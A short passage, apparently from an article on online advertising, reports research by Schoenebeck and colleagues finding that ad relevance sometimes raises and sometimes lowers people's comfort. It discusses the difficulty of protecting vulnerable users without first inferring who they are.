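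Schoenebeck and colleagues also found that people were sometimes more and sometimes less comfortable with an ad when its topic was relevant to them. A system that maximizes clicks treats relevance as an improvement in every case. The researchers suggest that people with health, money or relationship problems may need stricter protection, but a platform would have to infer who these people are before it could give that protection only to them.
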